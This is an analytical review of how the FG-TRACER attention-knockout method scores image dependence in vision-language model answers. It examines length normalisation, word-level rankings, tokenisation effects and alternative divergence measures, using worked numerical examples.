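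For token $i$ of the original answer, let $p_i$ be the probability before blocking and $\hat p_i$ the probability after. Saporita and colleagues multiply these across all $L$ tokens, take the $L$-th root of each product, and calculate the relative change:

$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_i\qquad \hat p=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\hat p_i\qquad \Delta=\frac{\hat p^{1/L}-p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}\times 100$$

The $L$-th root of the product is the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

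They explain the root with an example from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, where answers averaged 125 tokens. Suppose blocking lowers every token's probability by 5%. The product then shrinks to $0.95^{125}$, or about 0.0016, of its original value, a change of −99.84%. With the root, the change is −5%, the same as for each token.

They also repeated their Llama 3.2-Vision experiments without the root. The pattern across layers remained visible for short answers but became hard to make out for captions and step-by-step answers. The root makes the results easier to read, which is a good reason to use it, but the comparison doesn't show that an average per token is the right thing to measure. A smaller product always has a smaller root, so for any single answer the root can't change which layers matter most. It only spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near −100%.

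### How the window affects the score

In their supplement, Saporita and colleagues test windows of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 15 layers for Llama 3.2-Vision on two of their three datasets. The order of the stages stayed the same and the drops grew with window size, much as Zhang and colleagues had found for one-word answers. Saporita and colleagues chose nine layers because windows of three or five showed mainly local effects, while 11 or 15 disrupted the model too much. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses three layers by default and also reports that its findings hold for other window sizes.

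A nine-layer window covers just under a quarter of the 40 layers in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but about a third of the 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. If every fifth layer of Llama 3.2-Vision is a cross-attention layer, as in the research models Meta described, a nine-layer window blocks the image in only one or two layers, and a three-layer window sometimes blocks it in none. A smaller drop in one model than in another may therefore reflect the model's design rather than how much it uses the image.

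### The same number as a change in perplexity

Dividing the two roots gives a simpler form of the measure:

$$\frac{\Delta}{100}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\right)^{1/L}-1=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\right)-1$$

The measure divides each token's probability after blocking by its probability before, takes the geometric mean of these ratios and subtracts 1.

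The version with logarithms is also safer to compute. A product of 125 probabilities of 0.5 is about $2\times10^{-38}$, close to the smallest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store at full precision, and the product for a longer answer would soon round to zero. Two studies of factual knowledge in language models, *Inside-Out* (2025) and *LUMOS* (2026), write the length-normalised probability in both forms. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) credits Malinin and Gales with popularising this measure in 2020 and calls it a heuristic. FG-TRACER's new step is to use it with attention knockout.

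The length-normalised probability is also the reciprocal of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. FG-TRACER's measure is therefore

$$\frac{\Delta}{100}=\frac{\text{perplexity before blocking}}{\text{perplexity after blocking}}-1$$

and a score of −50% means that blocking doubled the perplexity of the answer. In the invented example of the London bus, the perplexity of the caption rises from about 2.0 to about 9.9, so its score is roughly −80%.

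An average doesn't show which tokens lost probability. In the 125-token example, the score was −5% because every token lost 5%. The score would be about the same, at −5.4%, if three tokens fell to a tenth of their probability and the other 122 didn't change. Those three tokens could be the numbers the model read from the chart, in which case the correct answer would depend on them entirely. So a long answer can have a small score even when a few of its tokens depend heavily on the image.

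### Results for whole answers

Saporita and colleagues applied FG-TRACER to LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks. The models answered questions about text in photographs (TextVQA), wrote captions (COCO), and reasoned step by step about charts before giving a final answer (ChartQA). The researchers kept only correct answers, about 2,000 per model and task, except that LLaVA-1.5 had only 400 on ChartQA. The models' ChartQA results therefore differ in which charts they cover as well as in how the models processed them.

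Blocking the text positions from the image mattered mostly in the early to middle layers, but the details differed between models:

- LLaVA-1.5 showed two drops, starting in the earliest layers, as Zhang and colleagues had found.
- Llama 3.2-Vision showed one, starting at its first cross-attention layers.
- Qwen2.5-VL also showed one, but not until the middle layers.

Blocking the last position from attending to itself made little difference in the first two models but a large difference in Qwen2.5-VL's earliest layers. Blocking it from attending to the text mattered at two stages in all three models. Saporita and colleagues interpret the first stage as reading the prompt and the second as working out the answer from text positions that already hold image information.

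This resembles the account Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2025) gave in their earlier study, *Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision*. They describe four stages in how Llama 3.2-Vision, one of these models, answers questions: it interprets the question, combines it with the image, reasons about the task and predicts the answer. For questions about documents, the model combined text and image later than for simpler tasks, so the layers that matter depend on the task even within one model.

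The direct route mattered more in FG-TRACER's experiments than in Zhang and colleagues' work. On TextVQA, the last position took information directly from the image after the text positions had done so. Saporita and colleagues suggest that the models need fine visual detail to read text in an image. The direct route also mattered for captions in all three models, although it weakened in LLaVA-1.5's last layers. On every task, Qwen2.5-VL used it more in its final layers than the other models did. These results agree with earlier evidence that a model relies more on the direct route when the prompt doesn't contain the words of the answer.

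### Comparing short answers with long ones

TextVQA also showed the largest effect of blocking text positions from the image. This may be because the models rely more on the image there than in the other tasks, as Saporita and colleagues conclude, but the root could produce the same result by itself. A TextVQA answer is often just the word on a sign, while a caption or a chain of reasoning also contains many tokens that the model can predict from the text, and these pull the average towards zero.

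Suppose that blocking cuts each token of a three-token answer to 30% of its original probability, and that in a 125-token answer it cuts ten tokens to 30% and the other 115 to 99%.

| | Three-token answer | 125-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that fall to 30% | 3 | 10 |
| FG-TRACER's score | −70% | −10% |
| Sum of the log ratios | −3.6 | −13.2 |

The short answer depends on the image seven times as much as the long one by FG-TRACER's score, but the long answer loses more than three times as much by the sum of the log ratios. Both figures are correct because FG-TRACER's score measures the average loss per token and the sum measures the total loss.

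Predictable tokens may also become more common as an answer goes on. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that, after about the twentieth token, the average log probability rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten further tokens, which multiplies the typical probability by about 1.16. FG-TRACER compares each token's probability under blocking with its original probability, so high probabilities don't directly improve the score. But a token that the earlier text makes predictable, like "bus" after "double-decker", will usually add a ratio close to 1 to the average.

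### The final answer after its reasoning

For ChartQA, Saporita and colleagues scored the whole step-by-step answer and, separately, the final answer with all of the reasoning in its prefix. When they scored the whole answer, blocking the last position from the text had a strong effect in every model, and LLaVA-1.5 was more sensitive than the others to cutting the text off from the image. When they scored only the final answer, that sensitivity fell sharply in all three models. Almost none remained in Llama 3.2-Vision or Qwen2.5-VL. A little remained in LLaVA-1.5, which the researchers attribute to its weaker reasoning. *LUMOS* also keeps the model's reasoning in the sequence when it scores answers to reasoning questions.

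They conclude that the reasoning already contains what the model needs for the final answer. The examples in their supplement make this plausible. In one, Llama 3.2-Vision reads the values 879 and 676 from a chart, subtracts the second from the first to get 203, and then gives 203 as its final answer, which only requires copying the number from the line above. The model depends on the image when it writes 879 and 676, and scoring only the final answer misses that dependence.

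In another test, they scored wrong answers on TextVQA and found the same pattern across layers as for correct answers. They infer that the errors don't come from a breakdown in how the models combine image and text. I would conclude only that the information takes the same route in both cases, since it could still be wrong or incomplete when it arrives.

### One word, several tokens

Saporita and colleagues score a single word with the same formula, taking $L$ as the number of tokens in the word. This causes a problem when blocking the image makes the first token much less likely but hardly affects the rest, as with "skate" and "board" in "skateboard".

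Suppose blocking reduces the first token's probability to 10% of its original value and each later token's probability to 99%. The scores below are calculated from the formula as an illustration and are not results from FG-TRACER.

| Tokens in the word | Ratios | Change in the product | FG-TRACER's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −90.0% | −90.0% |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.99 | −90.1% | −68.5% |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.99, 0.99 | −90.2% | −53.9% |
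| 4 | 0.1, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | −90.3% | −44.2% |

All four words became about ten times less likely, but the four-token word scores half as high as the one-token word. Rare words usually have more tokens than common ones, so ranking words by this score, as Saporita and colleagues do, can understate how much rare words depend on the image. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since "skateboard" may be one token in one model and two in another.

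*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of grammar in text-only models, found a similar bias. It compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs where the singular had two tokens and the plural had one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had a higher average log probability per token than the one-token form. The paper concludes that dividing by the number of tokens "appears to be too strong".

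Normalising matters less for short texts, because the product of two or three probabilities rarely becomes too small to use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers. In its tests on five sets of short-answer questions about images, raw probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better on three sets and slightly worse on two. The differences were no more than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence for raw probabilities, but it suggests that leaving out length normalisation does little harm for short answers.

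### Other ways to combine the tokens

The next table compares five measures on four invented words. The number in brackets for each token is its probability after blocking divided by its probability before.

| Measure | One token (0.1) | Early fall (0.1, 0.99, 0.99) | Late fall (0.99, 0.99, 0.1) | Spread out (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | −90% | −90% | −1% | −50% |
| Product | −90% | −90% | −90% | −88% |
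| FG-TRACER's score | −90% | −54% | −54% | −50% |
| Sum of log ratios | −2.30 | −2.32 | −2.32 | −2.08 |
| Largest fall in one token | −90% | −90% | −90% | −50% |

Scoring only the first token, as Kim and colleagues did for answers about videos, measures whether the image helped the model begin the word, but it almost entirely misses a fall that occurs in a later token. Scoring the largest fall in any one token shows whether the image was decisive at any point in the word. This method catches a late fall but understates one spread across several tokens, and a word with more tokens is more likely to have a large fall by chance.

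The product measures how much less likely the whole word became, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether a word depends on the image. The sum of the log ratios contains the same information, but it has no lower limit at −100% and can be added across words. For the London bus caption, the sums are −0.11 for "a", −3.00 for "red", −3.22 for "double-decker" and −0.02 for "bus". The total is −6.34, and "red" and "double-decker" account for 98% of it.

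The product or the sum is therefore better for comparing words, while FG-TRACER's score is more useful for comparing layers within long answers. If a paper reports the number of tokens alongside either score, readers can convert one into the other.

Token scores can also be combined in a weighted average. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the answer. *LookBack* (2026) scores responses about images with a geometric mean that gives more weight to visually relevant tokens. Such weighting would reduce the dilution in long answers. But a knockout experiment is supposed to find out which tokens are visually relevant, so weighting by visual relevance would assume part of the conclusion.

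### When the scoring changes the result

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, used summed log probabilities in a knockout study of video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 billion parameters, a video and two Italian sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. They took the sentence with the higher total log probability as the model's choice. They blocked the selected connections in every layer at once rather than in a window of layers.

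Before blocking any information flow, they compared this method with asking the model to answer "A" or "B". The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Difference between the sentences | Qwen2.5-VL, letter | Qwen2.5-VL, sentence | LLaVA-OneVision, letter | LLaVA-OneVision, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69% | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Causal | 84% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
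| Temporal | 77% | 43% | 73% | 44% |

For sentences about the order of events, the same models fell from well above chance to below it. Testa and colleagues suspect that the models prefer certain time words whatever the video shows. When the correct sentence contained "while", sentence scoring was right only 13% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL and 17% for LLaVA-OneVision, even with the video available. The total also tends to favour the shorter sentence, which may have contributed.

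Comparing the same sentence before and after blocking is less affected by this problem, because a fixed preference for a word affects both probabilities and cancels out of their ratio. The preference doesn't cancel when the experimenter compares two different sentences.

With this scoring, blocking the whole prompt from the video lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model and sentence type. Blocking only the response from the video changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The prompt already contained both candidate sentences, so this fits the earlier finding that models gather image information at the answer options when the prompt includes them.

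### Where a word ends

Even the plain product of token probabilities isn't quite the probability of a word. In most current models, the space between two words belongs to the token that starts the second word, so whether a word has ended depends on the next token. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, illustrate this with "mat" and "matron", which GPT-2 splits into "mat" and "mat" + "ron". The probability of the token "mat" covers both words, so the product for "matron" can never be higher than the product for "mat", even in "I was a matron in France". They also prove that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1.

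Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived the same correction. It multiplies the product by the probability that a new word starts after the word, and divides by the probability that a new word starts before it:

$$p(\text{word}\mid\text{prefix})=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid\text{prefix},x_{<i})\times\frac{p(\text{new word starts}\mid\text{prefix, word})}{p(\text{new word starts}\mid\text{prefix})}$$

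Here $x_1,\dots,x_L$ are the word's tokens, and the end of the text also counts as the start of a new word. The probability that a new word starts is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a space. The model has already calculated these probabilities, so the correction needs no extra pass.

FG-TRACER's formula doesn't include this correction, so in a knockout experiment it could assign a drop in probability to the wrong word. Suppose a model generates "a mat in the hall", and blocking the image barely changes the probability of the token "mat" but makes the word more likely to continue as "matron". The probability of the next token, "in", then falls, and the formula would assign that drop to "in" instead of "mat".

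| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "mat" | 0.40 | 0.38 | −5% |
| Probability that a new word follows "mat" | 0.95 | 0.30 | −68% |
| Corrected probability of the word "mat" | 0.38 | 0.11 | −70% |

The calculation assumes that a new word is certain to start after "a". Without the correction, "mat" seems to depend very little on the image, and the loss appears in the next word. Because "in" now competes with "ron", its probability falls by about 68%, even if the model is as likely as before to choose "in" once it has finished the word "mat". The preposition would then seem to depend strongly on the image. The correction assigns nearly all of the loss to "mat" and none to "in".

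It is hard to say how often this happens. Pimentel and Meister applied the correction to two earlier linguistic analyses, which used text-only models without blocking. They found statistically significant differences, but the conclusions stayed the same. The error should be largest when a word is also the beginning of longer words and blocking makes one of those longer words more likely.

The correction also requires deciding what counts as a word. Pimentel and Meister point out that "word's" is one word if only spaces separate words, and two if the apostrophe does too. "Double-decker" raises the same question. If the probability of "double" falls to a tenth of its original value and those of the remaining tokens hardly change, FG-TRACER gives the compound one moderate score if it counts as one word. If it counts as two, "double" gets a large score and "decker" almost none.

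## Which words are analysed, and which were found to depend on the image

Two thousand captions contain tens of thousands of words, and the rule for choosing which ones to score can largely determine what kind of word ranks highest. When Saporita and colleagues ranked words by attention knockout, the largest falls were for words such as "that", "showcasing" and "examine", while "food" hardly changed. This order is surprising, so it is worth checking how much of it comes from the models and how much from the procedure.

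### How the ranking works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the same correct answers as in the analysis of whole answers: about 2,000 per model and task, but only 400 for LLaVA-1.5 on charts.
2. Count how often each word occurs, and keep the words above the 90th percentile of frequency. This is roughly the most common tenth of the vocabulary.
3. Apply the image-to-text block in a sliding nine-layer window, and calculate each word's relative probability change at every step.
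4. Take the largest fall at any layer as the word's score.

The table shows the five largest and five smallest falls for each model, in per cent.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, largest | first −66.20, corresponding −62.30, shown −60.43, since −53.73, identify −50.09 | examine −76.91, look −69.93, arrange −64.44, subtract −57.71, final −57.04 | examine −62.22, following −38.59, find −37.14, section −34.20, associated −34.03 |
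| Charts, smallest | need −2.03, a −2.95, we −3.85, to −4.85, of −5.57 | need −2.61, of −3.15, at −5.21, we −6.68, the −7.12 | the −3.13, of −3.75, to −5.73, need −5.80, in −8.96 |
| Captions, largest | that −81.77, another −70.15, using −59.67, near −55.39, while −50.14 | showcasing −79.46, setting −79.21, features −65.01, situated −63.75, featuring −50.80 | while −65.50, setting −64.82, enjoying −56.08, another −54.52, next −53.39 |
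| Captions, smallest | food −1.25, of −2.48, to −4.84, his −6.42, a −9.98 | image −0.34, of −3.53, depicts −4.65, to −9.07, a −9.72 | image −0.60, by −3.48, of −4.90, are −7.41, to −7.53 |

Saporita and colleagues conclude that the words with large falls express relations in space or time, steps in a procedure, or context. In captions, "near" and "next" place things relative to each other, "setting" supplies context, and "while" links parts of the scene. In chart reasoning, "examine" and "subtract" name steps, and "first" and "final" put them in order. The words with small falls are mostly structural words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. The rest belong to stock phrases, such as "The image depicts" and "a plate of food", or organise the reasoning, as "need" does. Saporita and colleagues attribute the words with small falls to language priors.

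This is plausible because a model has to know where two things are to write "near", whereas the grammar of "a plate" already suggests "of". The contrast also appears in two tasks and in three models that connect image and text in different ways. Every word in the upper lists fell by at least 34%, compared with at most 10% for words in the lower lists.

The models' lists overlap much more for the small falls than for the large ones, though. "Of" is in all six lower lists and "to" is in five, but no word is in the upper list of all three models for either task. Some gap between the upper and lower lists is inevitable, because the table shows only the two ends of what is probably a ranking of hundreds of words.

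### What the frequency cut leaves out

One caption printed by Saporita and colleagues describes "a toucan in a cage, showcasing its vibrant colors and unique beak". "Toucan" is the word that most obviously comes from the picture, but it almost certainly fails the frequency cut because toucans are rare in COCO. "Showcasing" passes because the model uses it for many different scenes, including a breakfast in another printed caption.

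For a rough estimate of the loss, suppose the 2,000 captions average 20 words each and use 3,000 different words in total. Suppose also that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common word would then occur about 4,700 times. The cut would keep 300 words, the rarest occurring about 16 times, and drop the other 2,700.

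Most names of objects would be among the 2,700. This is a serious omission for captions, since *Communication breakdown* (2022) counted parts of speech and found that both people and captioning models mostly use nouns to refer to what is in a picture.

The cut probably affects the chart results even more. The numbers 879 and 676 from the earlier subtraction example, or a name such as "Colombia", come straight from the chart but may occur in only a handful of answers. The words common enough to pass the cut are mostly the vocabulary of step-by-step reasoning, which recurs whatever the chart is about. This helps explain why procedural words fill the top of the list. The ranking supports the claim that "examine" loses more probability than "the", but it can't show whether "examine" loses more than "879".

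Common object names such as "man" and "table" probably passed the cut for captions. None is in an upper list, so their falls must have been smaller than the fifth-largest, which was about 50% in LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2-Vision and 53% in Qwen2.5-VL. It is odd that "that" depends on the image more than "man" does.

Keeping only correct answers may exclude descriptions of things that aren't in the picture, which are the words one would most expect to come from the language prior. Saporita and colleagues don't define a correct caption, so it is unclear how many of these descriptions got through. For charts, a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. In one printed example, the model describes an axis showing deaths per 100,000 people as rising "in increments of 50%".

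### Why "features" falls and "depicts" doesn't

Llama 3.2-Vision begins some captions with "The image depicts" and others with "The image features". The two verbs have the same role in the sentence and nearly the same meaning, but when information flow is blocked, "depicts" falls by 4.65% and "features" by 65.01%. Saporita and colleagues classify "depicts" as part of a template and "features" as a word that gives context.

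Another explanation is that "depicts" is the model's default. Suppose the model always writes the more probable of the two verbs, and that without the image it gives "depicts" a probability of 0.75 and "features" 0.25. Some images barely change these probabilities, while others make "features" more probable than "depicts".

| | Probability of the chosen verb with the image | With the image blocked | Relative change |
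|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures where the model writes "depicts" | 0.80 | 0.75 | −6% |
| Pictures where the model writes "features" | 0.55 | 0.25 | −55% |

The invented numbers come close to the real scores. The model writes "features" only when something has raised its probability well above the usual level, and blocking the image removes that increase. The default verb is likely even without the image, so blocking lowers its probability much less. The score therefore partly measures how far the image moved the model from its usual wording. "That", "another" and "while" could rank high for this reason, and "man" could score lower because it is a likely word in captions anyway.

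The image does influence the choice of verb in this example, so the fall is real, but it may have little to do with the word's meaning. In the same model, "examine" fell by 77%. One printed answer includes "we must examine the chart", which would be equally true of any chart in the dataset. Another uses "we can look at the bar graph" instead. Blocking the image may simply have shifted the model from one verb to the other.

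The block may also have disrupted the text positions, regardless of what the image contained. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) raises this problem for knockout in general and addresses it by replacing the stored image vectors with those from a different picture. For "examine", one could use the vectors from another chart. If the word's probability stayed the same, the word would depend on having a chart but not on what the chart shows.

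### The largest fall at any layer

Choosing the largest fall favours noisy words, because even a word that doesn't depend on the image will show small rises and falls as the window moves, and the procedure picks the lowest point.

How much this matters depends on whether Saporita and colleagues averaged over a word's occurrences at each layer and then found the lowest point, or found the lowest point for each occurrence and then averaged. They don't say which in the paper or its supplement. They also give no confidence intervals and don't say how often each word occurred.

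Suppose a word's true change is zero, but individual occurrences vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Neighbouring windows overlap, so 40 window positions might amount to about five independent measurements. The lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The rarest and most common words in the earlier calculation would then have roughly the following scores.

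| Occurrences of the word | Average first, then take the lowest | Take the lowest first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −9% | −35% |
| 4,700 | −0.5% | −35% |

If Saporita and colleagues took the lowest point for each occurrence before averaging, a score as small as −1.25% would require almost no variation between occurrences. Their supplement also plots a single curve across the layers for each of 20 words, which suggests that they averaged first. In that case, noise probably can't explain falls of 60% or 80%, but it could still change the order of words with close scores, such as "near" at −55.39% and "while" at −50.14%. Noise also has a stronger effect at the top of the ranking, because picking the five largest scores from hundreds of words selects extremes a second time.

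A simple fix is to use half of the captions to choose the layer for each word and the other half to measure the fall at that layer. Repeating this with different random halves would also show how stable the ranking is.

### What a small fall leaves open

The ranking uses only the image-to-text block, which leaves open the direct route that mattered for captions in all three models. The 1.25% fall for "food" therefore shows that the model didn't need other text positions to read the image in any one window, but it may still have needed the image.

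The 20 curves in the supplement cover all four blocks, but only for Llama 3.2-Vision. The image-to-text block strongly affects the high-scoring words, mainly in the early to middle layers for the chart words. It has almost no effect on the low-scoring words, but these lose a lot of probability when the last position can't read the text. Saporita and colleagues take this as evidence that linguistic structure produces the low-scoring words. They don't mention the direct route when discussing these words, although the plots include it. A large effect of blocking the text is also ambiguous, because text positions can hold image information that reached them in layers outside the window.

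The prefix can also make a structural word easy to predict, just as "double-decker" did for "bus". "His" fell by only 6.42% in LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because the captions already contained "a man". Similarly, "are" is easy to predict after a plural noun.

*Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) made an early estimate of this kind with a captioning model. The model could attend to a "visual sentinel" instead of the image when the text was enough. It relied on the image heavily for "a" at the start of a caption but much less for "a" in "on a table", a difference hidden by a single average for each word.

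People seem to use pictures for structural words too. In *Multimodal Shannon Game with Images* (2023), participants guessed the next word of a sentence and did worst without the image for every part of speech, including determiners such as "a" and "the". The paper suggests that the picture helped them tell singular from plural. The analysis by word position used only 17 sentences, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

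### Grammatical words among the largest falls

The ranking doesn't separate content words from structural ones in the ordinary sense. "That" has the largest fall in the table, and it is a grammatical word. "While" and "since" are also grammatical words, and "near" is a preposition like "of". Conversely, "food" and "image" are nouns, and "depicts" is a verb. Saporita and colleagues' categories fit better, but they are broad enough to fit many words after the fact. If "that" had come out at the bottom, it would have fitted the structural group just as well.

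One could test the categories by asking people to sort the words without seeing the scores, then checking whether the relational and procedural words score higher. The test would need to include every word that passed the frequency cut, because words in the middle of the ranking are most likely to contradict the categories.

Some evidence also suggests that words like "while" do not generally depend on the image. In *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes*, Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2024) measured how much easier captions in 30 languages were to predict with the image than without it. For conjunctions, they found no consistent benefit across languages. However, they scored captions from existing datasets, whereas Saporita and colleagues scored captions the models had generated. A captioning model may write "while" mainly when the picture shows a second activity, and people may use the word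 more freely.

### Wrong answers look the same

The curves for wrong answers to TextVQA had the same shape as those for correct ones, which makes it harder to detect errors by checking whether an answer depends on the image.

The curves probably match because wrong answers can come from the image too. If a model misreads the number 879 on a sign as 819, the wrong digit still came from the image, so blocking the image would lower the probability of that answer as it would for the correct one. A large fall in probability suggests that the model used the image, but not that it read the image correctly.

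A small fall might be more informative, since it could mean that the model guessed from the question. But many guesses are correct, and a small fall can also have the other causes given above. Because the curves are averages over many answers, they could look the same even if the two groups had different spreads, in which case the measure might still identify some errors. Testing this would require scoring each answer and checking how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

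Some evidence suggests that image information can help when combined with other measures. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses visual signals to estimate how uncertain a model is about each token, and reports better results than earlier token-level methods. This seems more promising than using visual dependence alone.

### Other ways to choose the words

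The right way to choose words depends on the question. To find out whether nouns depend on the image more than verbs do, it makes sense to select words by part of speech and include every occurrence, as Haley and colleagues did. They averaged the scores of all the words in each class, then tested whether the average was above zero by randomly flipping the signs of up to 500 scores at a time. Nouns scored higher on average than adjectives, and adjectives higher than verbs. A rare noun such as "toucan" would count towards these averages. However, the averages are a poor guide to any particular word, because words in the same class vary a great deal.

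For individual English words, Haley and colleagues required at least 30 occurrences, which is easier to interpret than a percentile because the reader knows how much data is behind each score. "Photo" scored very low because captions often begin with the stock phrase "A photo of", much like "image" in Saporita and colleagues' ranking.

Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking to Learn*, trained a small model with a gate that sets how much weight each token gives to the image and to the text. The gate gave the image more weight for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words such as conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. But the model did about as well on their benchmarks without the gate, so the gate's weights are better evidence of how this model mixes its inputs than of which words need the image.

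Annotated objects are the natural choice for testing whether a model names things because it sees them. COCO marks the objects in its photographs with boxes, so an experimenter could select the words that refer to them and group rare names under a common label, counting "toucan" with the other birds. The experimenter could also block only the image tokens over the bird and compare the result with blocking an equal number elsewhere. However, words like "near" and "while" have no box, so this method can't test Saporita and colleagues' main claim.

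Testing that claim requires comparing relational words with structural words that are similar in other respects. "Of" is far more common than "near", but the experimenter can randomly sample as many occurrences of "of" as there are of "near". It would also help to match the words' probabilities before blocking, since blocking would lower a default word's probability less than an unusual word's. Neither Saporita and colleagues nor Haley and colleagues matched words in this way, and Ganescu and colleagues leave the effect of word frequency to future work.

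Haley and colleagues address a related problem, which is that "woman" is as concrete as "skateboard" but scores lower because it is easier to guess without the image. When they divided each score by how surprising the word was without the image, the scores agreed better with people's ratings of concreteness.

The last option is to score every word and select afterwards. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) does this for 213,677 image-caption pairs in 30 languages, comparing each word's probability with and without the image and applying the correction for spaces between words. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) presents VTRACE, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to each later one. It computes these contributions from the stored results of a single run and uses a few more runs, with the image or prompt replaced, to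 set the balance between the two.

Scoring every word with attention knockout would take little extra computation, because Saporita and colleagues already needed the probability of every token, before and after blocking, to score whole captions. A file with each word's score at every layer, its number of occurrences and its original probability would let other researchers apply a different frequency cutoff, or none.

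## Comparing predictions with and without the image (2025 to 2026)

Attention knockout can show which route image information takes to a word. To test only whether the word depends on the image, an experimenter can remove the image, keep the original answer, and compare the model's predictions at each position with and without the image. This blocks both direct and indirect routes, requires no choice of layers, and takes one extra forward pass for the whole answer.

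Much recent work of this kind comes from researchers who train models to reason about images and want to know which tokens in an answer rely on the image. They report high scores for numbers and object names, and low scores for words such as "since". These results seem to conflict with Saporita and colleagues' ranking, in which "since" had one of the largest falls. Part of the conflict may come from how the recent studies measure the change in predictions and what they replace the image with.

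### Measuring the change at one position

Suppose a model has written "a" and is about to choose a colour, with only three tokens to choose from. These are invented probabilities:

| Next token | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| white | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| black | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simplest measure is the probability difference for the token the model wrote, which is 0.60 for "red". The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the probability with the image divided by the probability without it. It is 1.39 for "red" and −1.39 for "white", where the negative value means the image made "white" less likely.

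The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio over every token the model could have written, weighted by the probabilities with the image:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\parallel Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution with the image and $Q$ the one without. For the table, the KL divergence is 0.83. KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It measures the difference between the whole distributions at a position, rather than the change in one word's probability. If "red" had a probability of 0.5 in both runs, but removing the image changed "white" from 0.4 to 0.1 and "black" from 0.1 to 0.4, the KL divergence would be 0.42 even though the probability of "red" stayed the same.

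In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer KL divergence to the change in entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, so it may stay almost the same even when the image changes the answer. For example, a model may be confident in the wrong word without the image and equally confident in the right word with it.

An exact KL divergence needs the probabilities of more than 100,000 tokens at every position. To save memory, Ye and colleagues estimate it from the written token alone. If $r$ is that token's probability without the image divided by its probability with the image, the estimate is

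$$r-1-\log r$$

This gives 0.64 for "red" and 1.61 for "white" or "black". The average of these values, weighted by how often the model would write each word with the image, is again 0.83, but a single estimate can be far from it. The estimates average to the correct value only if the model samples words according to their probabilities. For their analysis of words, Ye and colleagues had the model always write its most probable token. If they used the estimator there too, the example above would give 0.64 every time.

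The estimate also loses the sign of the change, so a word with a high score may be one that the image made less likely. Without the image, "white" became four times more likely and "red" four times less likely, yet "white" scores more than twice as high. If a word's probability falls tenfold without the image, the estimate is 1.40; if it rises tenfold, the estimate is 6.70.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, then averages the results. Swapping the two runs doesn't change its value, which can't exceed 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. For the table it is 0.19. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* uses this measure and divides each token's value by the total for the answer. The result is the token's share of the answer's dependence on the image, so a token can have a large share even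 if the answer hardly depends on the image.

### What takes the place of the image

Ye and colleagues block the text from attending to any image token but keep the tokens in the sequence. Deleting them would shift the positions of all the text that follows, which could change the predictions for reasons unrelated to the image. Their method amounts to attention knockout on every route and in every layer, so it has the same side effect of shifting the image's attention weight to the remaining connections.

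A blank image of the same size avoids both problems because it produces the same number of tokens and the model can still process them. But its color can also affect the prediction. If the original answer is "a black cat", a black rectangle might keep "black" probable and hide the word's dependence on the photograph.

Blacking out random patches leaves part of the scene visible, so the score depends on whether those patches happen to cover the object. Heavy noise affects the whole image but usually leaves some of it discernible. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026) adds noise only up to step 900, on a scale where 1,000 leaves nothing of the original, so that the model can still make out some aspects of the image.

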